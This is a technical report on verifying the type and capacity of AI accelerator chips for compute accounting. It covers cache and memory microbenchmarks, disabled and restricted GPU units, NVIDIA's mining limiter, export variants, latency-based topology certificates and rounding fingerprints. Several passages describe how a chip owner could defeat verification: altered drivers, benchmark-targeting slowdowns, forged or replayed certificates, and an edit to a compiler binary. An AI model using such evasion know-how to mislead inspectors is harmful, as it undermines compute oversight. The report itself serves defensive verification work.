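If someone altered the driver to give a total of 60 MB, the same 19 MB measurement would lead MT4G to report three parts of 20 MB, and the false total would look as well supported as the true one. A false total of 50 MB would fit less well, because the nearest fraction is a third, or 16.7 MB. The poor fit would show in MT4G's confidence value, which is based on the distance between the measured size and the rounded one. A verifier should therefore keep the unrounded measurement, which it can recover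 from the raw timings that MT4G can save.

### Replacing reported values with measurements

Vanecek and colleagues used vendor interfaces to look up values they would otherwise have had to measure. A verifier has a reason to measure more, and could replace most of these reported values with its own measurements.

An independent test could count a chip's multiprocessors by giving it a growing number of equal jobs, each large enough to occupy one multiprocessor. The total time stays level until there are more jobs than multiprocessors, then jumps because one job has to wait. In *AIbench*, Xiao and Wang (2024) did something similar on Huawei's Ascend 910, whose compute units Huawei calls AI cores. They had the chip copy an increasing number of 128 KB blocks of data and found that the time rose in steps, one for every 30 blocks. They concluded that 30 cores were working, although they describe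 the chip as having 32.

Huawei made five models of the first Ascend 910, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Xiao and Wang may have tested one with fewer active cores, or Huawei's software may have reserved the two missing cores. Either way, the test gave a better count of the cores available to a program than the architecture description did.

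To measure the size of main memory, the verifier could fill it with random numbers and read them all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip with 40 GB could not store 80 GB of it. The owner might keep the rest in the host computer's memory, but reading it back would take much longer. This test catches an owner who overstates the amount of memory but not one who hides some of it, because the driver can refuse to allocate the hidden part.

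MT4G's method for counting L1 caches might also count the parts of an L2 cache, using two multiprocessors instead of two cores. To count the arithmetic units in a multiprocessor, the verifier could time long runs of independent operations and calculate how many the multiprocessor completes per cycle.

The model name is a label, not a physical property, so the verifier can only infer it from the other measurements.

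### Settings that change a reading

On an NVIDIA GPU, MT4G's request to favour the L1 cache over scratch memory goes through the driver, so an owner who controls the driver could make it ignore the request. The verifier could check for this by repeating the test with each of the three available settings. The L1 cache should shrink as the scratch memory grows, and on an H100 the two should add up to roughly 256 KB each time. Programs can also change how much data newer NVIDIA chips fetch into the L2 cache at once, so the fetch size is a poor guide to the GPU model unless the verifier fixes that setting first.

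Lowering the core clock speed affects some delays more than others. The L1 cache runs on the same clock as the cores, so an H100's L1 delay should stay near 38 cycles at any speed. HBM has its own clock, so if only the cores slow down, a read from HBM takes fewer core cycles, though no less time. At half the core speed, MT4G's figure of 843 cycles would fall to somewhere between 422 and 843, because part of the path still runs on the core clock. A power limit mostly affects heavy arithmetic, when the chip draws the most power, so a pointer chase on one thread may not reveal it.

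A single-core test can fail to detect partitioning at all. This happened when the MT4G team compared a whole A100 with its "4g.20gb" partition, because one core can reach 20 MB of L2 cache in either case. The team's software read the active setting from an NVIDIA library rather than inferring it from the timings.

A test on all the available multiprocessors at once would have shown the difference. The partition has four of the seven compute slices, so it should reach about 57% of the arithmetic rate of all seven, and a memory test would show only 20 GB. The L1 cache in each multiprocessor stays the same, so the verifier would recognize A100 multiprocessors but count too few of them. The shortfall could mean a partition, but vendors also sell chips with some multiprocessors disabled.

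A virtual machine adds another layer of software between the test and the chip. The owner of the physical machine controls that layer and can decide which parts of the accelerator the virtual machine can access. The cache-sharing test that failed on the MI300X needs to place threads on particular compute units, which the virtual machine did not allow. An inspector could insist on direct access to the physical machine, but a cloud customer usually can't.

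Even the number of accelerators can depend on settings or on what the software counts as one device. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has eight physical cores, but the default setting pairs them, so software counts four cores with 24 GiB of memory each (*DIFFLET*, 2026). Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, and *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists its peak rates per die. JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference* gives figures per TensorCore, Google's name for a large compute block, and some TPUs have two. Multiplying a per-die rate by the number of chips underestimates a 910C cluster's compute by half, a larger error than the EU's 30% margin allows.

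### Accelerators without hardware caches

Most of MT4G's methods depend on caches that the hardware manages. TPUs, Trainium and Ascend chips mostly have fast on-chip memory that software controls instead. The program or its compiler decides in advance what to copy there and when. If an array is too large for this memory, the compiler rejects it or splits it up, so there is no sudden delay to measure.

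| Accelerator | Common ways to write a test | Final translation to machine code | Fast on-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | CUDA, HIP, PTX | ptxas (closed) | Hardware caches and scratch memory |
| AMD data-centre GPU | HIP, AMD assembly | LLVM (open) | Hardware caches and scratch memory |
| Google TPU | JAX, Pallas | Google's TPU compiler | Software-managed |
| Amazon Trainium | NKI | Amazon's Neuron compiler | Software-managed |
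| Huawei Ascend | TIK, AscendC, Bisheng C++ | Huawei's compilers | Software-managed in each core, with a shared L2 |

**Huawei Ascend.** Of the three, Ascend chips are the ones independent researchers have measured in the most detail. Xiao and Wang measured how much work each part of an Ascend 910 core does per clock cycle. They found that its matrix unit multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices per cycle, which takes 8,192 FLOP. Thirty cores at 900 MHz would therefore reach about 220 TFLOP/s. Xiao and Wang report 216 TFLOP/s, 16% below the 256 TFLOP/s that *SGEMM-cube* (2025) gives for a 32-core Ascend 910A.

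Xiao and Wang's memory sizes are closer to values reported by Huawei's software than to independent measurements. To find the size of a buffer, they declared larger and larger arrays until the software rejected one. This gave 248 KB for one buffer in each core, while Xue and colleagues list 256 KB (8 MB across the 910A's 32 cores). The software may reserve the other 8 KB. Xiao and Wang also depended on Huawei's compiler to build the tests and on Huawei's profiler for data on how long operations took.

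One of their bandwidth results can't be correct for main memory. They report 2,850 GB/s between global memory and the chip, more than twice the 1.2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth that Xue and colleagues list for the 910A. The 2,850 GB/s figure is close to 30 times their own single-core measurement, so the data may have come from somewhere nearer the cores.

Xue and colleagues tested newer Ascend chips. They measured 259 TFLOP/s on a 910B and 324 TFLOP/s on one die of a 910C when multiplying large matrices in FP16, a 16-bit format. Those rates are 88% and 86% of the peaks in their table. The peaks look calculated rather than measured, because they equal 8,192 FLOP per cycle per core, for 20 cores at 1.8 GHz and 25 cores at 1.85 GHz. The measured rates are a lower limit on what the chips can do with Huawei's software, and Xue and colleagues warn that some results could change as the software matures.

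One table lists 20 cores for the 910B, while *ENEC* (2026) lists 24 for the 910B2. At the same clock speed, the 24-core chip would have 20% higher peak throughput, so "910B" is too broad a label for compute accounting. Timing the cores could show which version a prover has.

The transfer speed between buffers could also help identify a chip that has no hardware caches. On an Ascend 310P, *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) measured 205 GB/s between two buffers in a core, but 48 GB/s when the data went through main memory. Nobody appears to have tested whether such figures distinguish one Ascend model from another.

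A pointer chase wouldn't find the size of a Google TPU's on-chip memory. The compiler schedules memory transfers before the program starts, as *The Case for TPU-Accelerated Analytical Query Processing* (2026) explains, but a pointer chase reveals each address only as it runs. The paper says that a single read of this kind interrupts the chip's normal flow of work and forces extra trips to HBM. The test would therefore show how the TPU handles a program that suits it badly.

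The size of that memory wouldn't always identify the chip anyway. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists 128 MB for both the TPU v5p and its successor Ironwood.

Matrix multiplication is more useful. A TPU's matrix unit is a square grid of multipliers, and matrices that don't fill the grid waste part of it. Google notes that Ironwood's grid is 256 × 256, so models that use blocks of 128 use it less efficiently. A verifier could time multiplications of many sizes and look for sizes where efficiency changes. *SCALE-Sim TPU* (2026) offers some support for this. It simulated a 128 × 128 grid and found that the predicted cycle counts increased linearly with times measured on a TPU v4.

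Google publishes TPU microbenchmarks for arithmetic, HBM, networking and transfers to the host. Anyone can inspect them, but they run through Google's compiler. Even programs written in Pallas, Google's language for low-level TPU code, pass through Google's Mosaic compiler. According to *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), the code then undergoes final optimisations at a level close to machine code. TPU instruction width also varies between generations, so a verifier can't compile a test once and run it on every generation.

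**Amazon Trainium.** Amazon's NKI language gives programmers fairly direct control of the chip. *A Multi-Engine Dataflow for MoE Decoding on AWS Tranium* (2026) used it to program a Trainium3's compute engines and to move data explicitly between HBM and on-chip memory. The same access would let a verifier time each engine and transfer separately. But *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that Amazon does not officially support combining NKI with custom programs for one of the engines, a group of eight general-purpose cores.

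The 2026 work on Trainium, which includes *DIFFLET*, is mostly about making AI models run faster. *DIFFLET* takes its hardware description from Amazon's documentation. There is still no independent study of Trainium comparable to MT4G or the Blackwell papers, so a verifier would have to make its own reference measurements on chips it trusts.

Three less common accelerators, from Cerebras, SambaNova and Graphcore, pose a similar problem. Their compilers assign parts of a model to different areas of the chip, so a model may run slowly because the hardware is weak or because the compiler has left much of it idle. *DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of each chip's units that the compiler uses, but it takes the hardware specifications from the vendors' white papers. It tests Cerebras's older CS-2 system because too little chip-level data was public for the newer CS-3.

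### How much open-source software helps

AMD's GPUs give a verifier the most control because the compiler and the Linux driver are open source and AMD publishes the instruction set. A verifier can read the code, build its own copy and check the resulting machine instructions against AMD's documentation, but the card still runs AMD's firmware.

On NVIDIA GPUs, open-source compilers can produce PTX but normally need NVIDIA's ptxas to turn it into machine code. NVIDIA has published source code for its Linux kernel driver since 2022, but closed firmware on the GPU handles much of the driver's work. Undocumented instructions are a nuisance when measuring a cache, but a bigger obstacle for timed challenges, which may need exact control over every instruction.

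Open code mainly protects a verifier from the vendor. It does little to stop a prover from changing the software on its own machine, and may make that easier. Closed software can be changed too. To switch off the "cutlass" behaviour, maknee wrote a short script that overwrote seven letters in the ptxas file. A prover could edit other vendor software in the same way, for example to make the driver report a different model name.

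A verifier can best protect a measurement from tampering by controlling the host computer. It could move a sample of PCIe cards to its own machine, install a driver from a trusted source and run tests it compiled earlier. The owner's driver and virtual machines could not then affect the result, though altered firmware on the card still could. This is harder with SXM modules, which need a special server board, and harder still with TPUs, which mostly sit in Google's data centres and run on its host machines.

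## Undisclosed, disabled and restricted hardware features

A chip may not match its published description, even when the software on the host computer is trusted. Vendors have published wrong specifications, and they routinely disable part of the silicon. NVIDIA has also sold chips that slow down for certain kinds of work. The best-documented cases come from gaming and cryptocurrency mining, where many people own the same card and compare test results in public.

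### The GTX 970's last half-gigabyte

NVIDIA launched the GeForce GTX 970 gaming card in September 2014 alongside the more expensive GTX 980. It told reviewers that the two had the same memory system, with 4 GB of memory, 2 MB of L2 cache and 64 render output units (ROPs), which write finished pixels to memory. Owners then noticed that memory use on the 970 tended to stop at 3.5 GB, while a 980 doing similar work used all 4 GB. Their benchmarks also showed that the last part of the 970's memory was much slower than the rest.

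NVIDIA ran similar tests, got the same results and corrected the specification in January 2015. *GeForce GTX 970* (Smith, 2015), an article on the hardware site AnandTech, gives the true figures as 1.75 MB of L2 cache and 56 ROPs.

The cause was a disabled block of L2 cache and ROPs. The GTX 970 has eight memory channels, each carrying up to 28 GB/s. On the GTX 980, every channel reaches the multiprocessors through its own block. NVIDIA disabled one of the eight blocks on the GTX 970, so two channels had to share a connection. The card therefore spreads most data over seven channels, which gives 3.5 GB of memory at 196 GB/s, and treats the last 0.5 GB as a separate region at 28 GB/s. Tom's Hardware's *The Real Nvidia GeForce GTX 970 Specifications* lists the same two speeds. The card can't read from both regions at once, so it reaches the advertised 224 GB/s only by reading from one while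 writing to the other.

NVIDIA said its marketing staff had not known the new design let engineers disable half of such a pair, and had assumed everything was active. Smith believed this, mainly because NVIDIA had so little to gain from the false figures, but they went uncorrected for four months.

The driver fills the fast region first, so a benchmark that used less than 3.5 GB would have shown nothing unusual. A test of pixel output wouldn't have exposed the missing ROPs either, because the card's 13 multiprocessors can each produce four pixels per clock cycle, or 52 in total, which is too few to keep even 56 ROPs busy.

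The owners' timings showed that the published specification was wrong, but the corrected ROP count came from NVIDIA. A verifier with the same measurements could have rejected the specification without being able to correct it.

NVIDIA's query program had correctly reported 1.75 MB of L2 cache on the GTX 970 all along, but nobody followed up the mismatch with the reviewers' guide. Two popular third-party tools, GPU-Z and AIDA64, missed the mismatch because they did not allow for disabled ROPs. A verifier should therefore record what the vendor's software reports even when it doesn't trust the software, because a conflict with the vendor's documents is a reason to measure the hardware.

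### A limit on one kind of work

The GTX 970's memory was slow for every program that used the last half-gigabyte, but in February 2021 NVIDIA introduced a limit that depended on what the program was doing. People were buying up gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded whoever found certain numbers by trial and error. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, the limiter combined changes to the hardware, the firmware and the driver.

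The RTX 3060's mining limiter failed within weeks. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, described a test driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter's code and let the card mine at full speed. The card checks that its driver carries NVIDIA's signature, which keeps out software that other people have altered, but it accepted this driver because it was NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA withdrew the driver and said it had included internal development code by mistake, but copies were already in circulation.

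NVIDIA seems to have dropped the limiter in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the new driver's release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that one RTX 3080 Ti made 75 million attempts per second with the old driver and over 103 million with the new one, an increase of 37%. A user cited by TechPowerUp saw the rate double, to 112 million. The two tests used different mining programs, which may explain the difference in results.

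PC Gamer ran its test on Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with a nearly identical algorithm. The same cards had always mined some other currencies at full speed. A verifier who tested a card by mining one of those currencies or running a game would have found no sign of a limit.

A prover that wanted to under-declare its hardware would need a limiter that slowed the verifier's benchmark but not training, the reverse of NVIDIA's. There is no public evidence that anyone has built one. But NVIDIA's limiter shows that a driver can recognise a workload and slow it selectively, and NVIDIA's compiler already treats programs differently if "cutlass" is in their name. A fixed, published benchmark would be easy to target because its code is the same on every visit. Miners had a strong incentive to defeat NVIDIA's limiter, and most eventually could, but a prover would have no reason to defeat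 a limiter it installed itself.

The verifier's best defence is to vary its tests and make them resemble training. It could also run the developer's own training code for a few minutes and compare the speed with its benchmark results. If training runs faster than should be possible given those results, something has slowed the benchmark.

### A mining card from the A100 family

NVIDIA announced a separate line of mining cards along with the limiter. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, uses the same compute die as the A100, with 70 working multiprocessors instead of 108. Ethereum mining depended mostly on memory speed, so NVIDIA kept the fast memory but made only 8 GB of it available and restricted much of the arithmetic that other customers would want.

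The blogger niconiconi tested one of these cards in October 2023 in *All GB/s without FLOPS*. NVIDIA never published a white paper for the card, so *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) estimated its unrestricted performance from the A100's documentation and a public database. The table compares the test results with the estimates. The last integer figure in the table is niconiconi's number for the A100, scaled to 70 multiprocessors.

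| CMP 170HX | Measured | Estimate without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,355 GB/s | 1,493 GB/s |
| Integer arithmetic | 12.5 trillion operations/s | 13 trillion operations/s |
| FP16, ordinary units | 41.9 TFLOP/s | 50.5 TFLOP/s |
| FP32, separate multiplications and additions | 6.3 TFLOP/s | 6.3 TFLOP/s |
| FP32, fused multiply-add | 0.39 TFLOP/s | 12.6 TFLOP/s |
| FP64, fused multiply-add | 0.18 TFLOP/s | 6.3 TFLOP/s |

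A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single instruction, which counts as two FLOP. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps, so most AI and scientific software relies on the instruction. Using it doubles the arithmetic rate on a normal chip, but cut the FP32 rate to a sixteenth on the CMP 170HX.

That ratio is evidence of a deliberate restriction. At 1.41 GHz, 70 multiprocessors supply 98.7 billion multiprocessor-cycles per second, so each one completed about 64 separate FP32 operations per cycle but only two fused multiply-adds. There is no obvious technical reason why a circuit that can do 64 multiplications or 64 additions in a cycle could do only two fused multiply-adds. A verifier could notice this without any documentation from NVIDIA, and without knowing the true clock speed or number of multiprocessors, which cancel out when it divides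 one rate by the other.

The same calculation also indicates how many cores the card has. A program that niconiconi ran listed 8,960, because it assumed 128 per multiprocessor, while Xing lists 4,480, or 64 per multiprocessor. The measured 64 operations per cycle support the lower figure. For the L2 cache, the card's software reported 32 MB, while Xing gives 8 MB. A cache-timing test could help decide between them.

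The card's measured speed depends heavily on the program. niconiconi ran a fluid simulation that reached 27% of an A100's speed in its original form and 90% in a version that avoided the fused instruction. In Xing's FP16 tests, two synthetic benchmarks showed no restriction, but PyTorch, a common framework for training AI models, reached only about 6.3 TFLOP/s. A verifier who wants an upper limit on what a chip can do must therefore look for the program that suits it best, because popular software may give a figure several times too low.

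Xing also ran a small language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Processing a prompt depends mainly on arithmetic, while generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The card generated text at 39–78% of the speed predicted from an A100's results, but processed prompts at only 14–45% of the predicted speed, even with a version of the software that avoided the slow instruction. Xing suspected that the software could not use the card's Tensor Cores. niconiconi had reached a similar conclusion after a stress test ran no faster with the Tensor Core option on than it did on the ordinary units, though that test tried only one mode.

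Power readings were misleading too. Standard stress tests drew about 60 to 75 watts from a card rated at 250 because the restriction left most of the chip largely idle. At first, niconiconi took the low power and low speed for signs of a hardware fault. A memory-heavy simulation drew up to 180 watts.

### Units switched off at the factory

Both the GTX 970 and the CMP 170HX contain parts that NVIDIA disabled before sale. This is normal, because large chips often have small manufacturing defects and a vendor can disable the faulty unit and still sell the chip. As Smith explains, the GTX 970's design let NVIDIA disable smaller pieces than before, so it lost less of the chip to a single defect. Two cards of the same model can have different units disabled.

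Even an expensive accelerator may have disabled units. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, the A100's die has 128 multiprocessors, of which NVIDIA enables 108. Vanecek and colleagues infer that the die of AMD's MI210 also has 128 compute units, because its 104 active units have identification numbers ranging from 0 to 127.

That inference is less well supported than the A100 figure. The numbers come from AMD's software, and their sequence can have gaps. Engineers often reserve identifiers in powers of two, so a highest number of 127 might mean 128 reserved identifiers but fewer physical units. AMD's design documents, or a photograph of the bare silicon, would be better evidence.

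Timing measurements can provide some evidence of disabled compute units. MT4G's cache-sharing test identifies units that have a scalar cache to themselves, so a verifier could count the units that appear to have a disabled neighbour. The count would be a minimum, because if AMD disabled every unit that shares a cache, no program could reach that cache to test it. The timings also can't show whether a disabled unit is defective or working.

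### When a limit is permanent

A speed test measures what a chip can do on the day of the test, and whether the result still holds later depends on what imposes the limit. A software update can remove a limit in the driver, as the mining limiter's history shows. A limit in firmware is harder to remove because the card usually accepts only versions that the vendor has signed. Some limits are set in fuses, tiny links on the chip that the manufacturer sets once, and engineers generally treat those as permanent.

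The CMP 170HX shows the risk of relying on either of the last two. In 2023 niconiconi thought signed firmware made it unlikely that anyone would bypass the card's limits. In 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that software alone could raise the memory of an 8 GB card to as much as 64 GB and recover some of its processing power. A researcher publishing as Kate then went further with a physical attack. TechRadar reports that her cards reached up to 80 GB of memory and 120 to 126 multiprocessors, more than NVIDIA enables on an A100. In one FP16 benchmark, a restored card reached 85.9 TFLOP/s, against about 72.5 for an A100. That benchmark used only the ordinary arithmetic units, so it doesn't measure Tensor Core speed, which matters most for training. NVIDIA had not commented publicly.

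A verifier who filled the memory of an unmodified CMP 170HX would have found 8 GB, about a tenth of the memory inside the package. Ordinary programs couldn't reach the rest, so more careful timing wouldn't have found it.

It is also hard to predict how much of the hidden hardware works. Tom's Hardware points out that a buyer can't know in advance whether NVIDIA disabled a card's memory because of a fault or only to create a cheaper product. One of the ten cards Kate examined had only 64 GB of memory that worked, instead of 80 GB.

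These attacks apply to one old die, and the physical attack would be slow at scale. Kate needed between one and 48 hours per card, so 10,000 cards would take at least 10,000 hours of work. A software attack is much easier to copy across a cluster. The vendor has an even simpler route, because it can sign new firmware itself. If the prover designed the chip, as Google did with its TPUs, a verifier can't treat a firmware limit as permanent.

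Some limits are safe to rely on because no update can repair a broken multiprocessor or add a circuit that the designers left out. But from outside, a defective unit looks the same as a healthy one that the vendor has disabled. Repeating a test under several driver versions can reveal a limit in the driver, as it did for the RTX 3080 Ti, but it can't distinguish a unit disabled by a fuse from a defective one.

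### Export variants

Vendors also restrict chips to comply with export rules. According to NVIDIA filings cited by Xing, the United States barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022, extended the ban to the A800 and H800 in October 2023, and restricted the H20 in April 2025. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but can do far less arithmetic per second.

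The A800 differs from the A100 mainly in its slower links to other chips, so no test on a single chip would reliably tell them apart. The verifier would have to time transfers between connected accelerators. Confusing the two would not change the peak rate in the compute formula, though the slower links could lower a large cluster's utilisation.

Mistaking an H20 for an H100 is more serious, because a developer could pass off H20s as the H100s it had to account for. This could deceive a verifier who ranked chips by memory bandwidth, since the H20 has more than the H100. Timing a large matrix multiplication would expose the substitution, because the H20 has lower peak compute throughput.

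### Why one measurement is not enough

The H20 and the CMP 170HX have fast memory but weak arithmetic, so a bandwidth test alone would overestimate their computing power. The GTX 970 passes any memory test that stops at 3.5 GB. A useful inspection therefore has to cover memory size and bandwidth, ordinary and matrix arithmetic in several number formats, and the links between chips. The results also have to come from the same device in the same session, or the prover could use a different chip for each test.

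The combined measurements are a strong check against over-declaration. Each good result shows that the chip has at least a certain level of one property, and the chip must reach the claimed model's level on every property measured. An unmodified CMP 170HX declared as an A100 would come close on bandwidth but fail on memory size and matrix arithmetic.

Under-declaration is harder to detect, but measuring several properties helps because the owner has to disguise them all consistently. If the owner slows only matrix multiplication, the chip may have an unusual ratio between its speeds at two kinds of arithmetic, as the CMP 170HX does, or caches that match those of a faster model. Those mismatches would give the verifier a reason to investigate, even if they did not reveal the chip's full speed.

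Disabling whole multiprocessors leaves fewer clues. The verifier could recognise the design and count the active units, as with a partitioned A100. To put an upper limit on the number of hidden units, it would also need to know how many the die contains (128 on an A100), which it could learn only from the vendor or by examining the silicon.

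## Telling one accelerator model from another

MT4G measured GPUs whose models were already known, but a verifier has to work out the model from the measurements. Researchers have tried to do this by timing memory reads from every multiprocessor, which reveals how a chip's memory is laid out, and by examining the last digits of its arithmetic results, which depend on the design of its matrix units.

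### Mapping memory by its delays

On a large chip, each multiprocessor is closer to some parts of memory than to others, and reads from the closer parts return sooner. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used these differences to find out what customers can learn about a rented GPU by running programs on it when they can't get a signed report from the vendor.

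The program picks 64 locations spread evenly across most of the HBM. The multiprocessors take turns, so only one reads at a time, and each measures its delay to every location with a pointer chase that bypasses the caches. For a B200, this produces a table with 148 rows, one for each multiprocessor, and 64 columns.

Suppose a much smaller chip has four multiprocessors and two memory regions, A and B. Multiprocessors 1 and 2 read from A in 280 cycles and from B in 310, while 3 and 4 take 310 cycles for A and 280 for B. Anyone could sort these into two pairs by eye. For a real chip, Alpay and Alpay treat the table as a graph, or network, in which each multiprocessor is a point. In the usual form of this method, the link w_ij between multiprocessors i and j is stronger the more alike their delays are. The program then assigns a number v_i to each multiprocessor so as to minimise

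Σ w_ij (v_i − v_j)²

The numbers must add up to zero and have a fixed sum of squares, which rules out giving every multiprocessor the same number. The solution is called the Fiedler vector. Multiprocessors with similar delays get similar numbers, so the program can sort the multiprocessors by number and split the list in two.

It then correlates the delays of the two groups. A correlation near −1 means the memory closest to one group is furthest from the other, as in the small example. A correlation near 0 is not evidence that the memory is divided.

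| GPU | Multiprocessors | Split | Correlation | Extra delay to the far side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | none | 0.00 | none |
| H200 | 132 | 66/66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74/74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

The V100 has a single L2 cache, the H200 has an L2 cache in two parts, and the B200 has two dies joined by a fast link.

### Comparison with other measurements

Alpay and Alpay rented five GPUs, each a different model, so their results don't show how much chips of one model vary. Other researchers have measured the same layouts. Liu, Chen and Carlson (2026), in *DGNA*, tested an A100 and an H100, and Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, tested H200s and B200s. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) covers the H20. All three papers report two-part memory, but with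 a much larger difference between near and far reads than Alpay and Alpay found.

| GPU | Study | Near HBM (cycles) | Far HBM (cycles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Liu and colleagues | 385 | 546 | 161 |
| H100 | Liu and colleagues | 554 | 728 | 174 |
| H20 | *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy* | 530–570 | 700–750 | about 170 |
| H200 | Fan and colleagues | 490 | 655 | 165 |
| B200 | Fan and colleagues | 552 | 920 | 368 |
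| B200 | Alpay and Alpay | 278 | 308 | 30 |

The 278 cycles in the last row is less than the 364 that Fan and colleagues measured for the nearer part of the B200's L2 cache, so Alpay and Alpay's program was probably not timing ordinary reads from HBM. Liu and colleagues also found a smaller step of 32 cycles within each half of the H100's L2 cache, and the 31 cycles on the H200 may be the same kind of step. Either way, a verifier shouldn't use the 30- and 31-cycle figures as reference values.

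The exact 66/66 split is also an unreliable way to identify an H200. The H200 has 132 of its die's 144 multiprocessors enabled, in eight clusters, and the disabled ones differ from chip to chip. Fan and colleagues show an H200 with 68 multiprocessors on one side of the memory and 64 on the other. Another of the 28 H200s they mapped has only ten working multiprocessors in one cluster, and no division of its clusters into two sets of four gives equal halves. A verifier who insisted on 66/66 would reject both genuine chips. The equal halves in Alpay and Alpay's results may come from their method, because cutting a sorted list in the middle always produces equal groups, and their paper does not say where they cut.

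For compute accounting, a bigger problem is that so many models have two-part memory. The A100 and the H100 both do, although their peak arithmetic rates differ by a factor of 3.2. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports the same layout for the H800. Memory delays are more informative than the layout. Liu and colleagues measured 218 cycles to the nearer part of the L2 cache on the A100 and 295 on the H100. Counting multiprocessors would also have separated the V100, H200 and B200, without a graph.

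The choice of load instruction can distort these delays. Liu and colleagues found that on the A100, a special NVIDIA instruction for reading from the L2 cache took about 350 cycles, and sometimes about 500, to fetch data that an ordinary read fetched in about 200. The two instructions gave similar delays on the H100. A verifier should therefore use the same instruction for the inspection and the reference measurements.

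An owner could also hide the two-part layout. One of the H200's partition settings provides 64 multiprocessors, 30 MB of L2 cache and 71 GB of memory. Fan and colleagues found that all 64 multiprocessors were on one side of the chip, so a customer who received only that partition would probably find no split.

### What the topology certificate proves

Alpay and Alpay tested whether the delays stay constant by running an RTX 5090 gaming card at full load for six hours and measuring the delays about once a minute. A multiprocessor's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. Each set of measurements had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. This is strong evidence that heavy use doesn't disturb the measurement, but a single continuous run can't show whether the pattern stays the same after a reboot or with a new driver.

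The abstract also reports that the method "separates distinct Blackwell dies with 100.0% accuracy". The two dies were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, different products with 170 and 188 multiprocessors. Alpay and Alpay took the delay pattern of each multiprocessor, removed differences in average and scale, and looked for the most similar pattern among all the others. The best match always came from the same card. With only one card of each product, the test can't show whether the difference lies in the product or in the individual card. They acknowledge that they did not test two chips of one model. Telling such chips apart is a separate problem, which *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) studied with 24 H200s.

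Timing internet connections from 169 measuring stations to the B200's host computer placed the computer within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

The program summarizes its measurements and produces a certificate containing hashes of the summary, the source code and the settings. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A verifier can check the certificate without a GPU by recomputing the hashes and applying the published decision rule to the summary.

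Matching hashes prove that the files belong together, but not that a chip produced them. A dishonest provider could invent a table of delays with two clear groups, add a little noise, compute the hashes and issue a certificate that passes. It could also copy genuine measurements from another machine. Alpay and Alpay consider this kind of replay attack and argue that a substitute chip would not reproduce the original's delays. But a provider that had a copy of the original's measurements could send those instead of measuring the substitute.

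To show that the data came from a live chip, the verifier would have to control the host computer or set an unpredictable task with a deadline. If the verifier has run the program on a machine it trusts, the hashes would still reveal any later change to the record.

### Why chips round differently

A computer stores each number with limited digits, so it rounds many results, and the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and adding the other 4 again leaves 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it stores as 1,010.

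Matrix units add several products at once. The unit lines up the products with the largest one and usually cuts off any digits beyond a fixed number of places. Vendors don't document how many products each unit adds at once or how many places it keeps. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out both for 11 NVIDIA GPUs by multiplying carefully chosen numbers and examining the results.

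| GPU | FP16: products added at once | FP16: binary places kept | FP8: products added at once | FP8: binary places kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | – | – |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Based on these figures, one short sum can distinguish an A100 from an H100. In this test, the matrix unit adds 1 and four copies of 2^−25, a number whose only 1 is in the 25th binary place. The H100 keeps 25 places, so it includes the four small numbers, which total 2^−23, and returns 1 + 2^−23. The A100 keeps only 24 places, so it drops all four and returns exactly 1.

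AMD's chips differ from NVIDIA's and from one another. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 4,194,304 − 4,194,304 − 0.000001. The correct answer is −0.000001, but most matrix units return 0, and AMD's MI300X returns −0.25. With a number as large as four million in the sum, the MI300X's matrix units can represent the last term only in steps of 0.25, and they round down instead of towards zero. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) reports that the matrix units on the older MI100 add each group of products exactly and round only at the end.

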